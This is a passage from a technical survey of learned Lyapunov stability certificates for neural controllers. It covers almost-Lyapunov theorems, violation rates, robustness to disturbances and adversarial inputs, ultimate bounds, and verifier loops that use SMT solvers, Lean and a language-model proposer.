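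V(xₜ) ≤ e^(−λ₁t)V(x₀) + Mε^(1/n),

for some rate λ₁ between 0 and λ and some constant M. They present this as an almost Lyapunov result, but the first half of the proof relies on a simpler argument. As in the 2014 almost Lyapunov theorem, every state in Ω has a good state within a distance of order ε^(1/n). With bounds on the derivatives of f and V, this gives V̇ ≤ −λV + Cε^(1/n) everywhere. V can then rise only where it is already below about Cε^(1/n)/λ.

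The argument shows that if the decrease condition fails only on a small set, the resulting error is bounded. It does not require a non-vanishing vector field but, unlike the 2020 theorem, it does not allow V to increase at points far from the target.

The error term shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. Cheng and colleagues estimate the violation rate by uniform sampling for five tasks. The last column below, calculated from their rates, gives ε^(1/n) as a share of the value it would have if V failed throughout the region.

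| Task | State variables | Violation rate | Remaining share of ε^(1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | 4 | 0.5% | 27% |
| Neural lander | 6 | 1.1% | 47% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 3D quadrotor | 9 | 1.3% | 62% |
| F-16 | 16 | 2.4% | 79% |

For the F-16, V satisfies the condition on 97.6 per cent of the region, yet the error term is only about a fifth smaller than if V failed everywhere. Halving the term would require shrinking the bad set by a factor of 65,536. Cheng and colleagues describe the low violation rates as strong support for the theorem, but they do not calculate C or M, so the rates do not show how close to the target the aircraft must end up. The rates also do not show that the 2020 theorem's volume condition is met, because Cheng and colleagues compute neither its threshold nor the size of the bad set's separate components. In the earlier six-dimensional illustration,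 the permitted patch was about two parts in 10¹⁴ of the band. The lander's violation rate of 1.1 per cent is some 500 billion times larger, although its constants will differ from those in the illustration.

Other steps of the proof are doubtful:

- The theorem assumes that *some* control input makes V decrease outside Ω. Its conclusion concerns the input that the diffusion process actually picks, and a soft penalty does not ensure that this input is a suitable one.
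- The second half of the proof models the sampled controller as a noisy system whose V decreases in expectation. From a bound on the total change over many steps, it concludes that V eventually falls at every step. That does not follow. In the earlier example where each step multiplies x by 1.2 or 0.2, V falls in expectation but rises on about half of the steps forever.
- The appendix version of the theorem requires Ω to be invariant, a condition missing from the main text. Taken literally, this means that a trajectory entering the bad set never leaves it, which is the opposite of what the 2020 theorem proves.

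A separate result in the appendix bounds the violation rate for a V fitted to m states, much as Boffi and colleagues did, and again contains an unspecified universal constant. It assumes that the training states are independent and uniform over the region, but S²Diff trains on trajectories that it has steered towards the target, which satisfy neither assumption. The bound also includes an error from sampling the controls, which adding training states alone does not reduce.

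### Shen's certificates from recorded trajectories

In three 2025 papers, one with co-authors, Zhe Shen learns V from recordings of a controller whose code may be secret. Shen mainly allows violations of limited size and chooses the limit after seeing the data. None of the papers uses the almost Lyapunov theorem or fixes in advance what share of the states may violate the condition.

*Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (Shen, Kim and Sloth, 2025) uses V = xᵀPx and trains a small network to output a matrix L with P = LLᵀ, which keeps V positive. The loss penalises V̇ + λV whenever it exceeds a small negative margin. The method searches by bisection for the largest λ at which training still succeeds, then sets ε to the smallest number for which V̇ + λV ≤ ε on all the training trajectories. These λ and ε set the limits for a controller that keeps a robot arm away from obstacles.

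Their worked example is the linear system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − 2x₂. Training on ten trajectories with λ = 1.5 reaches zero loss after 547 passes. The equations are known, and direct calculation confirms that the learned P satisfies the decrease condition at every state, so V is an ordinary Lyapunov function. A quadratic V exists for every λ below 2, so 1.5 is not the maximum rate, contrary to their claim, but underestimating the rate does not compromise safety.

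For unknown systems, Shen and colleagues bound the violation rate on new trajectories. If k of m test trajectories violate the condition, the true rate is at most

k/m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

with confidence 1 − δ. To show a rate below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, this additive bound needs about 23,000 trajectories without a violation, compared with about 460 for the exact binomial bound. They also state that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. But 1 − δ is only the confidence in the bound, and a share of trajectories up to that bound may still violate the condition.

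Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificate from Data*, applies a similar method to the altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that met severe turbulence in 2024. With e as the altitude error and ė as its rate of change, a normal stretch of the flight gives

V = 0.2425e² − 0.0268eė + 0.4804ė², with V̇ ≤ 4.8871.

Training diverged on data from the incident itself. Shen concludes that the aircraft was stable in the first period and that the method found no certificate in the second.

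The first conclusion does not follow, because the condition no longer contains the term −λV. The inequality V̇ ≤ ε allows V to grow by ε per unit of time indefinitely. With ε = 4.8871 and time in seconds, V could reach about 17,600 after an hour, which corresponds to an altitude error of about 270 in the units of the data. This ε is the largest V̇ among the samples, and every finite recording has such a maximum, even if the system is diverging. The incident data would therefore satisfy V̇ ≤ ε for any fixed quadratic V and a large enough ε. The failure of training to converge does not show that no V satisfied the stated condition. Shen does caution that a failed search does not prove instability.

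In the abstract of *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, Shen (2025) promises "controlled violations of the stability condition" and high confidence. The paper uses the same inequality but sets no limit on ε or the share of violations, and it reports no experiment of its own.

### Other recent critics

No 2026 work seems to apply the almost Lyapunov theorem by name to a learned controller. Researchers still use critics as Lyapunov functions, but justify this with other arguments. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* starts from the difficulty of finding a V that decreases at every step under a learned controller. For linear systems with quadratic costs, it shows that adding a residual term turns the usual reward-predicting critic into a Lyapunov function.

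For a system with known dynamics, *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) keeps adjusting the critic's coefficients, within limits, while the controller runs, so that V decreases along the trajectory. This works only while some permitted adjustment satisfies all the constraints at once.

*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) derives a certificate from an estimated decrease, valid with a stated probability. The certificate covers one fixed pair of controller and V during deployment, but not the period when either is still being trained. The same restriction applies to Chang and Gao's method, whose controller and critic change together. A check on one version does not apply to the next, because retraining changes f, V and every constant in the theorem.

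### The case for an imperfect critic

Chang and Gao argue that stability should not depend on how an engineer designs the reward. With a separate critic, the reward can describe the task while V discourages unstable behaviour. For the two-legged robots, for example, the reward is for moving forward, and V concerns only keeping the joints near an upright posture. LAC cannot be used for this task because it needs a cost function that describes stabilisation.

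The best numerical evidence comes from S²Diff's landing task. When Cheng and colleagues removed both decrease terms from the loss for V, only 10 per cent of runs were safe and the average final distance was 0.65. With the exact-derivative term alone, every run was safe and the distance fell to 0.15, and adding the second term reduced it to 0.06. The decrease condition improved the controller, although the final V still violated it on about 1 per cent of the region.

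A stricter penalty did not always help. Reducing γ₂ from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the share of safe runs from 35 to 75 per cent, but reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the final distance from 0.06 to 0.12. For training, V only has to provide a useful direction for the controller at most of the states it visits, but a certificate also has to account for the rare states where V is wrong, because a trajectory could get stuck at one of them.

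Engineers can also use an imperfect critic to decide where to look for failures. Each red cell on the pendulum map marks a state from which they can start a simulation, measure the speed or collect more training data. But the fault may be in V rather than in the controller. LAC's critic had more violations near the target than Chang and Gao's, yet LAC's controller stabilised the pendulum in every trajectory they sampled.

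## Disturbances and adversarial inputs

A small bad set does little harm when the system's own dynamics carry the state through it. But a disturbance, or an attacker who can push the system, may return the state to the bad set repeatedly. The harm then depends on where the bad set lies and how long a push can keep the state there, and knowing the set's volume helps little in determining either.

The spiral example shows this. Suppose that 250 of the faulty discs sit side by side around the circle |x| = 0.8, which the almost Lyapunov theorem allows, and that a disturbance adds a velocity of 0.5 away from the origin. Without faults, the distance r from the origin would obey ṙ = −r + 0.5, and the state would settle at r = 0.5, inside the inner edge of the ring. Along the circle of discs, however, the shrink rate s averages only about 0.5, so the inward speed averages about 0.4, which is less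 than the outward push. A trajectory coming in from the outer edge stops moving inward near r = 0.80 and circles there forever, even though the discs cover less than 5 per cent of the ring and V still falls everywhere else in the ring despite the push.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the push breaks the condition b < ac₁. Inside the discs, V now rises at a rate of up to about 0.81, while ac₁ can be at most 0.28 if the bad set is to stay within the discs.

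### Constant and rapidly varying inputs

Adding an input u of size at most d to the original spiral with a single disc gives ẋ = f(x) + u. The speed in the ring is then at least 1.4 − d, and V̇ changes by 2x·u, which is at most 2d. At the centre of the disc, the undisturbed velocity is (0.008, −1.6), so the input (−0.008, 1.6) holds the state there indefinitely. The fault makes this only slightly easier, since holding the state at the same point without the fault takes an input of size 1.79.

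If the input is constant, f + u is still a function of the state with the same Lipschitz constant, so the tube, the curvature bound and the rest of Liu and colleagues' volume argument still hold with new constants. The minimum speed falls by d, the maximum speed rises by up to d, b rises by up to 2d, and a has to fall to about 2 − 2.86d to keep the bad set inside the disc. Because b starts at only 0.0128, even a tiny input is enough to remove the margin. The permitted area drops below the disc's area when d is just under 0.002, roughly a thousandth of the state's speed.

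If the input varies quickly, the state can pass through the same point twice with different velocities, and its path can have corners. The curvature bound then fails, and so does the volume argument that depends on it. V̇ also jumps whenever the input does, so V need not decrease as the state enters and leaves the worst states. The lower bound on speed still holds while d is below 1.4, but it doesn't prevent the state from moving in a loop.

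For the single disc, a cruder argument holds for any input. Inside the disc, the state moves in the negative x₂ direction at a speed of at least 1.57 − d. The disc is 0.02 wide, so the state leaves within 0.02/(1.57 − d) time units. This argument depends on the disc's width and the direction of the flow, so it may not extend to a long, thin patch of the same area, where an input could steer the state along the patch.

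### A time limit in place of a volume limit

Liu and Liberzon start from a limit on how long a trajectory can stay in the bad set. Their system is ẋ = f(x, u), where u may vary arbitrarily fast within a closed and bounded set, and the origin must be an equilibrium for every value of u. V must lie between two positive multiples of |x|². Let V′(x) be the largest value of V̇ at x over all admissible inputs. The bad set consists of the states where V′ exceeds −aV. Unlike V̇, V′ depends only on the state, so it changes continuously along a trajectory even when the input jumps.

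Two numbers then decide the matter. One is a constant c such that V′ never changes faster than cV inside the bad set. The other is T, the longest time that any input can keep the state in the bad set during one visit. For c > a², the theorem requires

T < (1/√c) · min{π/2, 2 artanh(a/√c) + 2 arctan(a/√c)},

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. When a is small compared with √c, the right-hand side is very close to 4a/c. If the inequality holds, the system is globally exponentially stable, with the same rate for every input.

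The earlier proof used volume only to limit the length of the path, and hence the crossing time. If we assume the time limit directly, we no longer need a minimum speed, a curvature bound or the condition on b. This assumption also excludes hidden equilibria, because an input that could hold the state in the bad set would make T infinite.

The proof compares V inside the bad set with its values at entry and exit. At entry V′ is at most −aV, and V′ can rise no faster than cV, so V stays below its entry value for at least (2/√c) artanh(a/√c). At exit V′ is again at most −aV, and the same argument backwards in time shows that V was above its exit value throughout the last (2/√c) arctan(a/√c). The limit involving π/2 keeps this backward comparison valid. If the crossing is shorter than the sum of these two periods, they overlap. During the overlap V is below its entry value and above its exit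 value, so V is lower at exit than at entry. Liu and Liberzon then show that each complete crossing lowers V at some fixed exponential rate, and combine this with the behavior of V outside the bad set.

The ring of 250 discs fails this test. If an input of size 0.5 can point in any direction, a crossing under the outward push takes 0.0125, but the time limit near the ring is about 0.006.

An added disturbance, as in ẋ = f(x) + u, moves the equilibrium away from the origin, so the theorem does not directly cover the disturbed system. Liu and Liberzon first study inputs of size at most k|x|, which vanish at the origin. If the system is exponentially stable under all such inputs, it is input-to-state stable under general inputs, meaning the state converges to a neighbourhood of the origin whose size depends on the largest input.

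Their example is a spiral with a faulty disc of radius 0.1 and k = 0.1. Outside the disc V′ = −V, and at its centre the worst input gives V′ = V/2. They obtain c = 30.54 and a time limit of 0.131. The disc spans 0.251 radians as seen from the origin, and dividing this angle by the rotation speed of 2 gives their crossing time of 0.125.

That calculation leaves out the input's effect on the rotation. An input that opposes the rotation can reduce the speed to 1.9, which raises the bound on the crossing time to 0.132, just above the limit. The conclusion still holds because the printed c is larger than necessary. The shrink rate changes only when the state moves towards or away from the disc's centre. Accounting for this lowers c to about 28.7 and raises the limit to 0.139.

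The state therefore ends up within ten times the size of the largest input. If the largest input is 0.01, this is a ball of radius 0.1, far from the fault. If it is 0.09, the ball has radius 0.9 and contains the whole disc, so the result no longer rules out the state staying there.

Liu and Liberzon acknowledge that there is no systematic way to bound T. For a learned controller, a map of the failed grid cells can help. If a cluster of failed cells has width w in some direction, and the state moves in that direction at a speed of at least m throughout the cluster, whatever the input, then T is at most w/m for that cluster.

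### Perturbed observations and changed dynamics

A controller that receives x + e instead of x computes the wrong control input. If the controller has Lipschitz constant K and the velocity of the state changes by at most G per unit of control, an observation error of size δ acts like an added input of size up to GKδ. With G = 1, K = 50 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.5, as large as the push that trapped the state on the ring of discs. An attacker who tampers with the sensor can also change the error at every moment, so the argument for constant inputs no longer applies.

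A heavier load or a worn joint changes f itself. If the change is permanent, the volume argument applies to the new dynamics, but the engineer must recompute the constants and check the bad set again. If only a limit ε(x) on the change in velocity is available, V must decrease under the worst change within that limit. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* trains and verifies the inequality

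∇V·f + |∇V|ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

outside a small ball around the target, where ω is positive away from the origin. The guarantee is only as reliable as ε, and the paper stresses that it does not certify an unknown system. If the model error is zero at the target and grows at rates of at most Kₓ with the state and Kᵤ with the control input, one can take ε(x) = (Kₓ + KᵤK)|x|. A steep controller is therefore a disadvantage here too.

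*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) makes both V and the controller depend on the machine's parameters. Training searches for the combinations of state and parameters that violate the Lyapunov condition most, then adds them to the training data. The controller can adapt to a changed parameter only if it receives the new value.

### When deployment differs from the test

An engineer can sometimes rescale a violation rate from the test states to the states the system meets in use. Let p be the probability density of the former and q that of the latter. If q(x) ≤ Mp(x) at every state, the violation rate in use is

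∫_Ω q(x) dx ≤ M ∫_Ω p(x) dx,

which is M times the rate in the test. With M = 5, a bound of 1 per cent becomes 5 per cent at the same confidence. To get back to 1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, the engineer needs about 2,300 clean samples instead of 460.

M can be large even when the two distributions look similar. If the test samples are uniform over a box and the states in use are uniform over a box inside it that is half as wide in every direction, then M = 2ⁿ for n state variables, which is 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve. If the system ever operates outside the tested region, no finite M exists. The engineer also needs evidence about q, which the test samples cannot supply. The rescaled rate applies to a single state, so at 5 per cent, a run of 1,000 steps may visit 50 bad states on average.

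The rescaling fails against an attacker because it requires M to be fixed without reference to the bad set Ω, and an attacker can study V and the controller before steering towards Ω. Suppose a uniform test has violation rate P and the attacker's states are uniform over Ω. The density ratio on Ω is then 1/P, and the bound is (1/P) × P = 1. Reducing P from 1 per cent to one in a million raises the ratio by the same factor and leaves the bound at 1. The attacker's limited strength may put some bad states out of reach, but showing this requires an argument about the dynamics, and more samples cannot replace it. The time limit of Liu and Liberzon is such an argument, since it covers every admissible input.

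### Training against the worst disturbance

The other defence is to leave no bad states in the certified region. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, do this for a pendulum that a motor holds upright. Uniform samples can miss thin regions of violation, so they also use gradient descent to search for the worst combinations of state and disturbance. They train on what the search finds, and a branch-and-bound verifier then checks the finished controller.

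In the first experiment, an unknown torque of up to 0.075 newton metres, a tenth of the motor's maximum, acts on the pendulum. The verifier must confirm two conditions for every state in a sublevel set of V and every such torque. The next state has to remain in the set, and, with V suitably scaled, its change in one step has to satisfy

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) ≤ γ²dₖ² − |eₖ|²,

where dₖ is the torque, eₖ consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and γ = 100. In the second experiment, the torque that reaches the pendulum may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 per cent, and V must not rise at all. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

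| Method | Unknown torque | 25% error in the control torque |
|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Same controller and V, new verifier | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| V trained, same controller | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The baseline replaces each nonlinearity with quadratic bounds, which makes the check fast but conservative. In the first experiment, the final area is 78 times larger than the baseline's. Most of that gain comes from the verifier, which alone enlarges the area 51 times, and training adds another 52 per cent. The full procedure takes 32 minutes in the first experiment and 115 in the second, compared with about two seconds for the baseline.

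After training, the gradient search found no violation up to an area of 13.1, slightly larger than the area the verifier could confirm. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations in the verifier, but there is a proof only for the smaller area.

The inequality for V gives a weak guarantee in the first experiment. Summing it over a long run with the torque always at its limit bounds the root-mean-square state by 100 × 0.075 = 7.5, in radians and radians per second, which is very large for a pendulum that should stay upright. The first condition is more useful because it guarantees that no sequence of torques within the limit can drive the state out of the certified region.

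## Guarantees up to a bounded error

The inequality that Junnarkar and colleagues verified allows V to rise by a limited amount when a torque acts on the pendulum. The guarantee is sharper if, apart from such an error, V also falls at a rate proportional to its own value. V then comes down along the trajectory to a level that depends only on the size of the error, however the error varies over time.

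### The ultimate bound

Suppose that V̇ ≤ −aV + c, where a is positive and c is a limit on the error. Multiplying by e^(at) shows that e^(at)V grows at a rate of at most ce^(at), and integrating from 0 to t gives

V(t) ≤ e^(−at)V(0) + (c/a)(1 − e^(−at)) ≤ e^(−at)V(0) + c/a.

The middle expression is a weighted average of V(0) and c/a, and the weight shifts to c/a over time. V therefore never exceeds the larger of the two, and it eventually stays below any level above c/a. The value c/a is the ultimate bound, which quantifies practical stability. If V ≥ k₀|x|², the distance from the target is at most √(c/(ak₀)) in the limit. A discrete-time system with V(xₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − a)V(xₖ) + c, for a between 0 and 1, has the same ultimate bound.

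Engineers usually check the inequality V̇ ≤ −aV + c only on a bounded sublevel set V ≤ v. The guarantee then requires c/a < v. Under this condition, V̇ ≤ −av + c < 0 on the boundary, so no trajectory can leave the set where the inequality was checked. If c/a is larger than v, the inequality allows V to rise at the boundary, so trajectories may leave the set and the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose the earlier system ẋ = −x + x³, with V = x², has an added disturbance of size at most δ. For x² ≤ 1/2, the undisturbed system satisfies V̇ ≤ −V, and the disturbance adds at most 2|x|δ ≤ √2δ to V̇. The guarantee therefore holds when √2δ < 1/2, which means δ below 0.354. This is close to the real limit, since a constant disturbance above 0.385 drives the state from the target to infinity.

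### Where the error comes from

If the real velocity differs from the model's by at most δ, V̇ changes by at most c = M₁δ, where M₁ is again the maximum length of the gradient of V.

A digital controller adds a second error because it computes its input every h time units and holds it in between. If L̄₀ is the state's maximum speed, the state moves by at most L̄₀h between updates. Holding the input therefore has the same effect as an observation error of up to L̄₀h and, with K and G as before, adds at most M₁GKL̄₀h to c.

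V itself may also be only an approximation of a true Lyapunov function V*. Suppose that V* satisfies V̇* ≤ −aV*, that V differs from it by at most e₀, and that their gradients differ by at most e₁. Then

V̇ ≤ −aV* + e₁L̄₀ ≤ −aV + ae₀ + e₁L̄₀.

In continuous time, an approximation V of a Lyapunov function V* must be close to it in gradient as well as in value, because the decrease condition depends on the gradient. For example, V* + 0.001 sin(1000x) is always within 0.001 of V*, but its slope can be wrong by 1. In discrete time, the condition uses only the values of V at the start and end of each step. If each value is wrong by at most e₀, the approximation adds at most 2e₀ to the change in V over a step.

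For example, let ẋ = u with the controller u = −x, on the region |x| ≤ 1. Here V* = x² and a = 2. Suppose the model error is at most 0.02, the controller updates every 0.01 time units, and the learned V is within 0.001 of V* in value and within 0.01 in slope.

| Source of error | Calculation | Contribution to c |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 2.01 × 0.02 | 0.040 |
| Input held between updates | 2.01 × 1.02 × 0.01 | 0.021 |
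| Approximation of V | 2 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.01 | 0.012 |

The total is about 0.073, so the ultimate bound on V is 0.036, far below the value of about 1 at the edge of the region. The state ends up within 0.19 of the target.

A constant model error of 0.02 would leave the state only 0.02 from the origin. The bound is loose because it uses the gradient and speed at the edge of the region. But the state eventually stays close to the set |x| ≤ 0.19, where the gradient and speed are smaller. Repeating the calculation there reduces the bound to about 0.09, and further repetitions reduce it to about 0.06.

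A single constant c covers disturbances up to one fixed size, whereas input-to-state stability covers disturbances of every size, with an ultimate bound that shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. The system ẋ = −x + x³ cannot have this property globally, because a large enough disturbance makes its state diverge.

### Errors everywhere and failures on a small set

Setting c to the largest value of V̇ + aV in the region turns any bad set into a bounded error. This is useful only if the states where V does not decrease lie close to the target. At any such state p, 0 ≤ V̇(p) ≤ −aV(p) + c, so the ultimate bound c/a is at least V(p).

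In the spiral example, V rises near the centre of the faulty disc, where V = 0.64. With a = 2, the largest value of V̇ + aV is about 1.293, so the ultimate bound on V is 0.646. This proves only that trajectories come in as far as the disc, whereas the almost Lyapunov theorem guarantees that they fall to V = 0.511.

The bounded-error argument uses only the value of V̇ at each moment, so it also holds for disturbances that vary arbitrarily fast.

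### ε-stability and the excluded ball

Numerical solvers have trouble near the target even without a disturbance. Many verifiers rely on SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. The engineer uses the solver to search for a state that violates the decrease condition. If the solver proves that none exists, the condition holds.

The solver dReal checks formulas containing functions such as sine to within a tolerance δ. It either proves that no state violates the condition or returns δ-sat, which means that some state violates the condition once it is tightened by δ. A δ-sat result doesn't settle whether any state violates the original condition. For ẋ = −x with V = x², the tightened form of V̇ < 0 is −2x² < −δ, which fails whenever |x| is at most √(δ/2). With δ = 10⁻⁶, dReal can keep returning states within 0.0007 of the origin, although V is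 a valid Lyapunov function.

Leaving out a small ball solves the numerical problem, but the remaining check does not prove ordinary stability. Ordinary stability requires that, for every radius τ, trajectories starting close enough to the origin never get further away than τ. In 2019, Gao and colleagues introduced ε-stability, which requires this only for τ ≥ ε. The system may do anything inside the ball of radius ε, including oscillate forever. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) expresses ε-stability as a special case of a more general notion of stability in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about differential equations.

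An ε-Lyapunov function proves ε-stability with the help of a second, smaller ball of radius ε′. For some numbers α > β > 0 and γ > 0, it must satisfy three conditions:

- V ≥ α outside the ball of radius ε;
- V ≤ β inside the ball of radius ε′;
- V̇ ≤ −γ outside the ball of radius ε′.

A trajectory that starts in the inner ball can never leave the outer one. To leave, V would have to rise from at most β on the edge of the inner ball to at least α on the edge of the outer ball, but V falls everywhere between them. The trajectory may leave the inner ball, but it must keep coming back, because V cannot fall at rate γ forever between the two balls.

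A trajectory that starts between the two balls may leave the outer one, so the outer ball need not be invariant. By contrast, the rules for proving set stability in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* require a separate proof that trajectories never leave the set.

For ẋ = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.01 and V = x², taking ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.05 gives α = 0.01, β = 0.0025 and γ = 0.004. Trajectories from |x| = 1 also reach the inner ball, because V falls at a rate of at least γ until they do. This argument gives an upper bound of about 250 time units, but they need at most 3.2. The condition V̇ ≤ −aV + c gives a much better estimate because it accounts for the fact that V falls faster when it is larger.

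All three conditions leave room for small errors, so a solver with a small enough tolerance will always confirm a valid ε-Lyapunov function, and a confirmation is always correct. For the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test case with two state variables, dReal can confirm a polynomial V of degree six with ε = 10⁻¹².

The check is harder when V has elongated level sets. If V lies between k₀|x|² and k₁|x|², the required gap between α and β forces ε′ < ε√(k₀/k₁). When k₁ is 100 times k₀, the solver has to check V̇ down to a tenth of ε, the radius in the guarantee.

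In exact arithmetic, shrinking the excluded ball would require little extra computation. Near the target, the margin of the decrease condition is typically proportional to |x|² and its slope is proportional to |x|, so a verifier can check the condition on boxes whose width is proportional to |x|. Each halving of ε′ then adds a shell with about as many boxes as the previous one. Going from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ adds only about 17 shells, so dimension is usually the larger obstacle.

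### The learner–verifier loop

Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) combined such a solver with a neural V and a learned controller. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit V and the controller to sampled states by reducing the Lyapunov risk.
2. Ask the solver for a state outside a small ball where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to the first step.
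4. Stop when the solver proves that no such state exists.

The final check covers every state in the region outside the ball, so the guarantee does not depend on how the training states were chosen or on the number of rounds. With repeated tests on random samples, the permitted chance of error must be divided among the tests.

The loop may never finish, however. New counterexamples can keep appearing because the chosen network cannot represent a valid V, or because no permitted controller stabilises the whole region.

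Even after a successful check, the guarantee covers only a sublevel set inside the checked region, and this set may be much smaller than the region. Suppose that V = x₁² + 100x₂² satisfies the decrease condition throughout the square [−1, 1]². The largest sublevel set inside the square is the ellipse V ≤ 1, which covers 8 per cent of the square's area.

Zubov's equation describes a V whose sublevel sets fill the whole region of attraction:

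V̇ = −ψ(x)(1 − V),

where ψ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Under suitable conditions, its solution rises from 0 at the target to 1 exactly at the boundary of the region of attraction. For ẋ = −x + x³ with ψ = 2x², the solution is V = x², which reaches 1 at |x| = 1. The earlier proof with the same V and a = 1 stopped at 0.71, because near the boundary V falls too slowly to satisfy a fixed exponential rate.

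In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, Li and colleagues use Zubov's equation to choose the training states and expand the training region in steps. Training can therefore move out towards the boundary of the region of attraction instead of staying in a region the engineer fixed in advance, but a verifier must still check the enlarged region.

### A language model in the loop

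*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural learner with a language model that proposes a formula for the certificate and, if the system has a control input, for the controller. The method excludes no neighbourhood of the target and does not count δ-sat as a proof. An SMT solver tries to prove most of the conditions. Those it can't settle go to a second language-model agent, which writes proofs for Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the first model, which can make at most five proposals per system.

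One of their examples has two state variables and dynamics that contain cos x₁. The proposed controller is u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), and the certificate amounts to V = x₁² + x₂². Trajectories that start within 0.6 of the origin must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2), so V only needs to decrease everywhere on the unit circle.

Two of the four solvers do not support cosines, dReal needs a bounded region, and the fourth timed out after 30 seconds. Lean accepted the agent's third attempt at a proof. On the unit circle, the controller terms add at least 1 to the rate at which V falls, the friction term is never negative, and the remaining term subtracts at most 0.7, so V falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

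Cao and colleagues test the method on 105 problems covering stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety. It solves 81, compared with 63 when the language model gets only one attempt and no feedback. Eighty of the problems come from the literature, but only seven of these have five or more state variables, so the team added 25 problems, 18 of them with at least five state variables. The method solves 15 of the 25 added problems. Each system had a 40-minute limit, and the full run took 2.5 hours.

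They also compare the two kinds of verifier on the 81 successful certificates. The times are averages over the systems that each verifier settled.

| Verifier | 41 polynomial systems | 40 other systems |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers alone | 41, in 1.7 s | 18, in 8.3 s |
| Lean alone | 30, in 512 s | 34, in 638 s |
| Both | 41, in 2.5 s | 40, in 239 s |

The last row is complete because these are the certificates that the combined method had already verified. The other two rows show that giving the solvers more time would not replace Lean. The solvers settled 58 certificates with a limit of 30 seconds per condition, and only one more with a limit of 15 minutes.

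Excluded balls and tolerances strongly affect the comparison with earlier tools. Five earlier tools were tested on the 51 problems that at least one of them supports. Together they solve 19 under their own conditions, but only 11 of those certificates pass the strict check. LLM2Cert solves 40 of the 51. The eight earlier certificates that did not pass are not necessarily wrong, since four received the inconclusive answer δ-sat and four failed a stricter version of their original test. An engineer who needs only ε-stability might reasonably accept some of them.

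These results do not transfer directly to neural controllers. The controllers and certificates in LLM2Cert are short formulas, which are much easier to reason about than a network with thousands of parameters. Cao and colleagues also verify the region given in each proposal without trying to enlarge it, so the region of attraction for a solved problem may be small.

### Certificates from an estimated decrease

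If the dynamics are unknown, a solver has no equation to check, but the learner can still estimate the change in V from recorded transitions and bound the estimation error. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* does this for a noisy system by treating the distribution of the state as the quantity to control. A few parameters ω, such as a mean and a standard deviation, describe the distribution. In the theorem's idealised setting, these parameters evolve deterministically, even though individual runs are random.

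Let r be the distance between ω and its target. If the estimated change in V is at most −σ(r) throughout the region, where σ is the required decrease, the true change satisfies

V(ωₜ₊₁) − V(ωₜ) ≤ −σ(r) + Δ₁ + Δ₂.

Here Δ₁ bounds the error in the estimated decrease, and Δ₂ bounds the effect of giving the controller an estimate of ω instead of its true value. V must fall wherever σ(r) exceeds Δ₁ + Δ₂. A companion theorem covers a learner that first fits a model of the dynamics. In that theorem, the error term is the effect on V of error in the model plus twice the error in V, as in the discrete-time calculation above.

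The paper computes these terms for a system with one state variable and normally distributed noise, where ω consists of the mean and standard deviation. With V = r² and σ(r) = 0.25r², the ultimate bound on V is 4(Δ₁ + Δ₂). The region contains means from −1 to 3 and standard deviations from 0.70 to 1.60, and the target is a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Recorded transitions | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Guaranteed final distance | Actual final distance |
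|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 1.3 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.0066 | 0.81 | 0.0061 |
| 400 | 0.089 | 0.0063 | 0.62 | 0.0056 |
| 800 | 0.068 | 0.0064 | 0.54 | 0.0053 |

With 800 transitions, the guaranteed distance is still about 100 times the actual one. Both errors are worst cases over the whole region, but only the errors near the target affect where the system settles. The final distance is also proportional to the square root of the error, so reducing the distance tenfold would require an error 100 times smaller.

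The example also has more data than most applications do, since the learner estimates each distribution from 20,000 samples. After deployment, the number of fresh samples per step has to keep growing, because the guarantee requires a single overall probability that the estimates are accurate at every future step.

The larger difficulty is that calculating Δ₁ required the true model. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics would have to bound this error in some other way. The theorem identifies which errors to bound, but even a valid bound may be too loose to be informative about performance, as the example shows. The paper also trains controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but does not compute certificates for them.

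### When complete checking is enough

If a verifier confirms the decrease condition at every state of D, the bad set is empty, and the ordinary Lyapunov argument proves everything the almost Lyapunov theorem would. The learner–verifier loop is therefore worth trying first for systems with two or three state variables, known equations and a small network. If the system is exponentially stable throughout the region and its dynamics are smooth enough, some V has no bad states there, so a counterexample is a reason to look for a better V before accepting an imperfect one.

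The almost Lyapunov theorem is useful when the search for a better V fails and the verifier can show that the violations lie only in a few small patches away from the target. If the violations all lie close to the target, an ultimate bound is simpler and requires fewer conditions.

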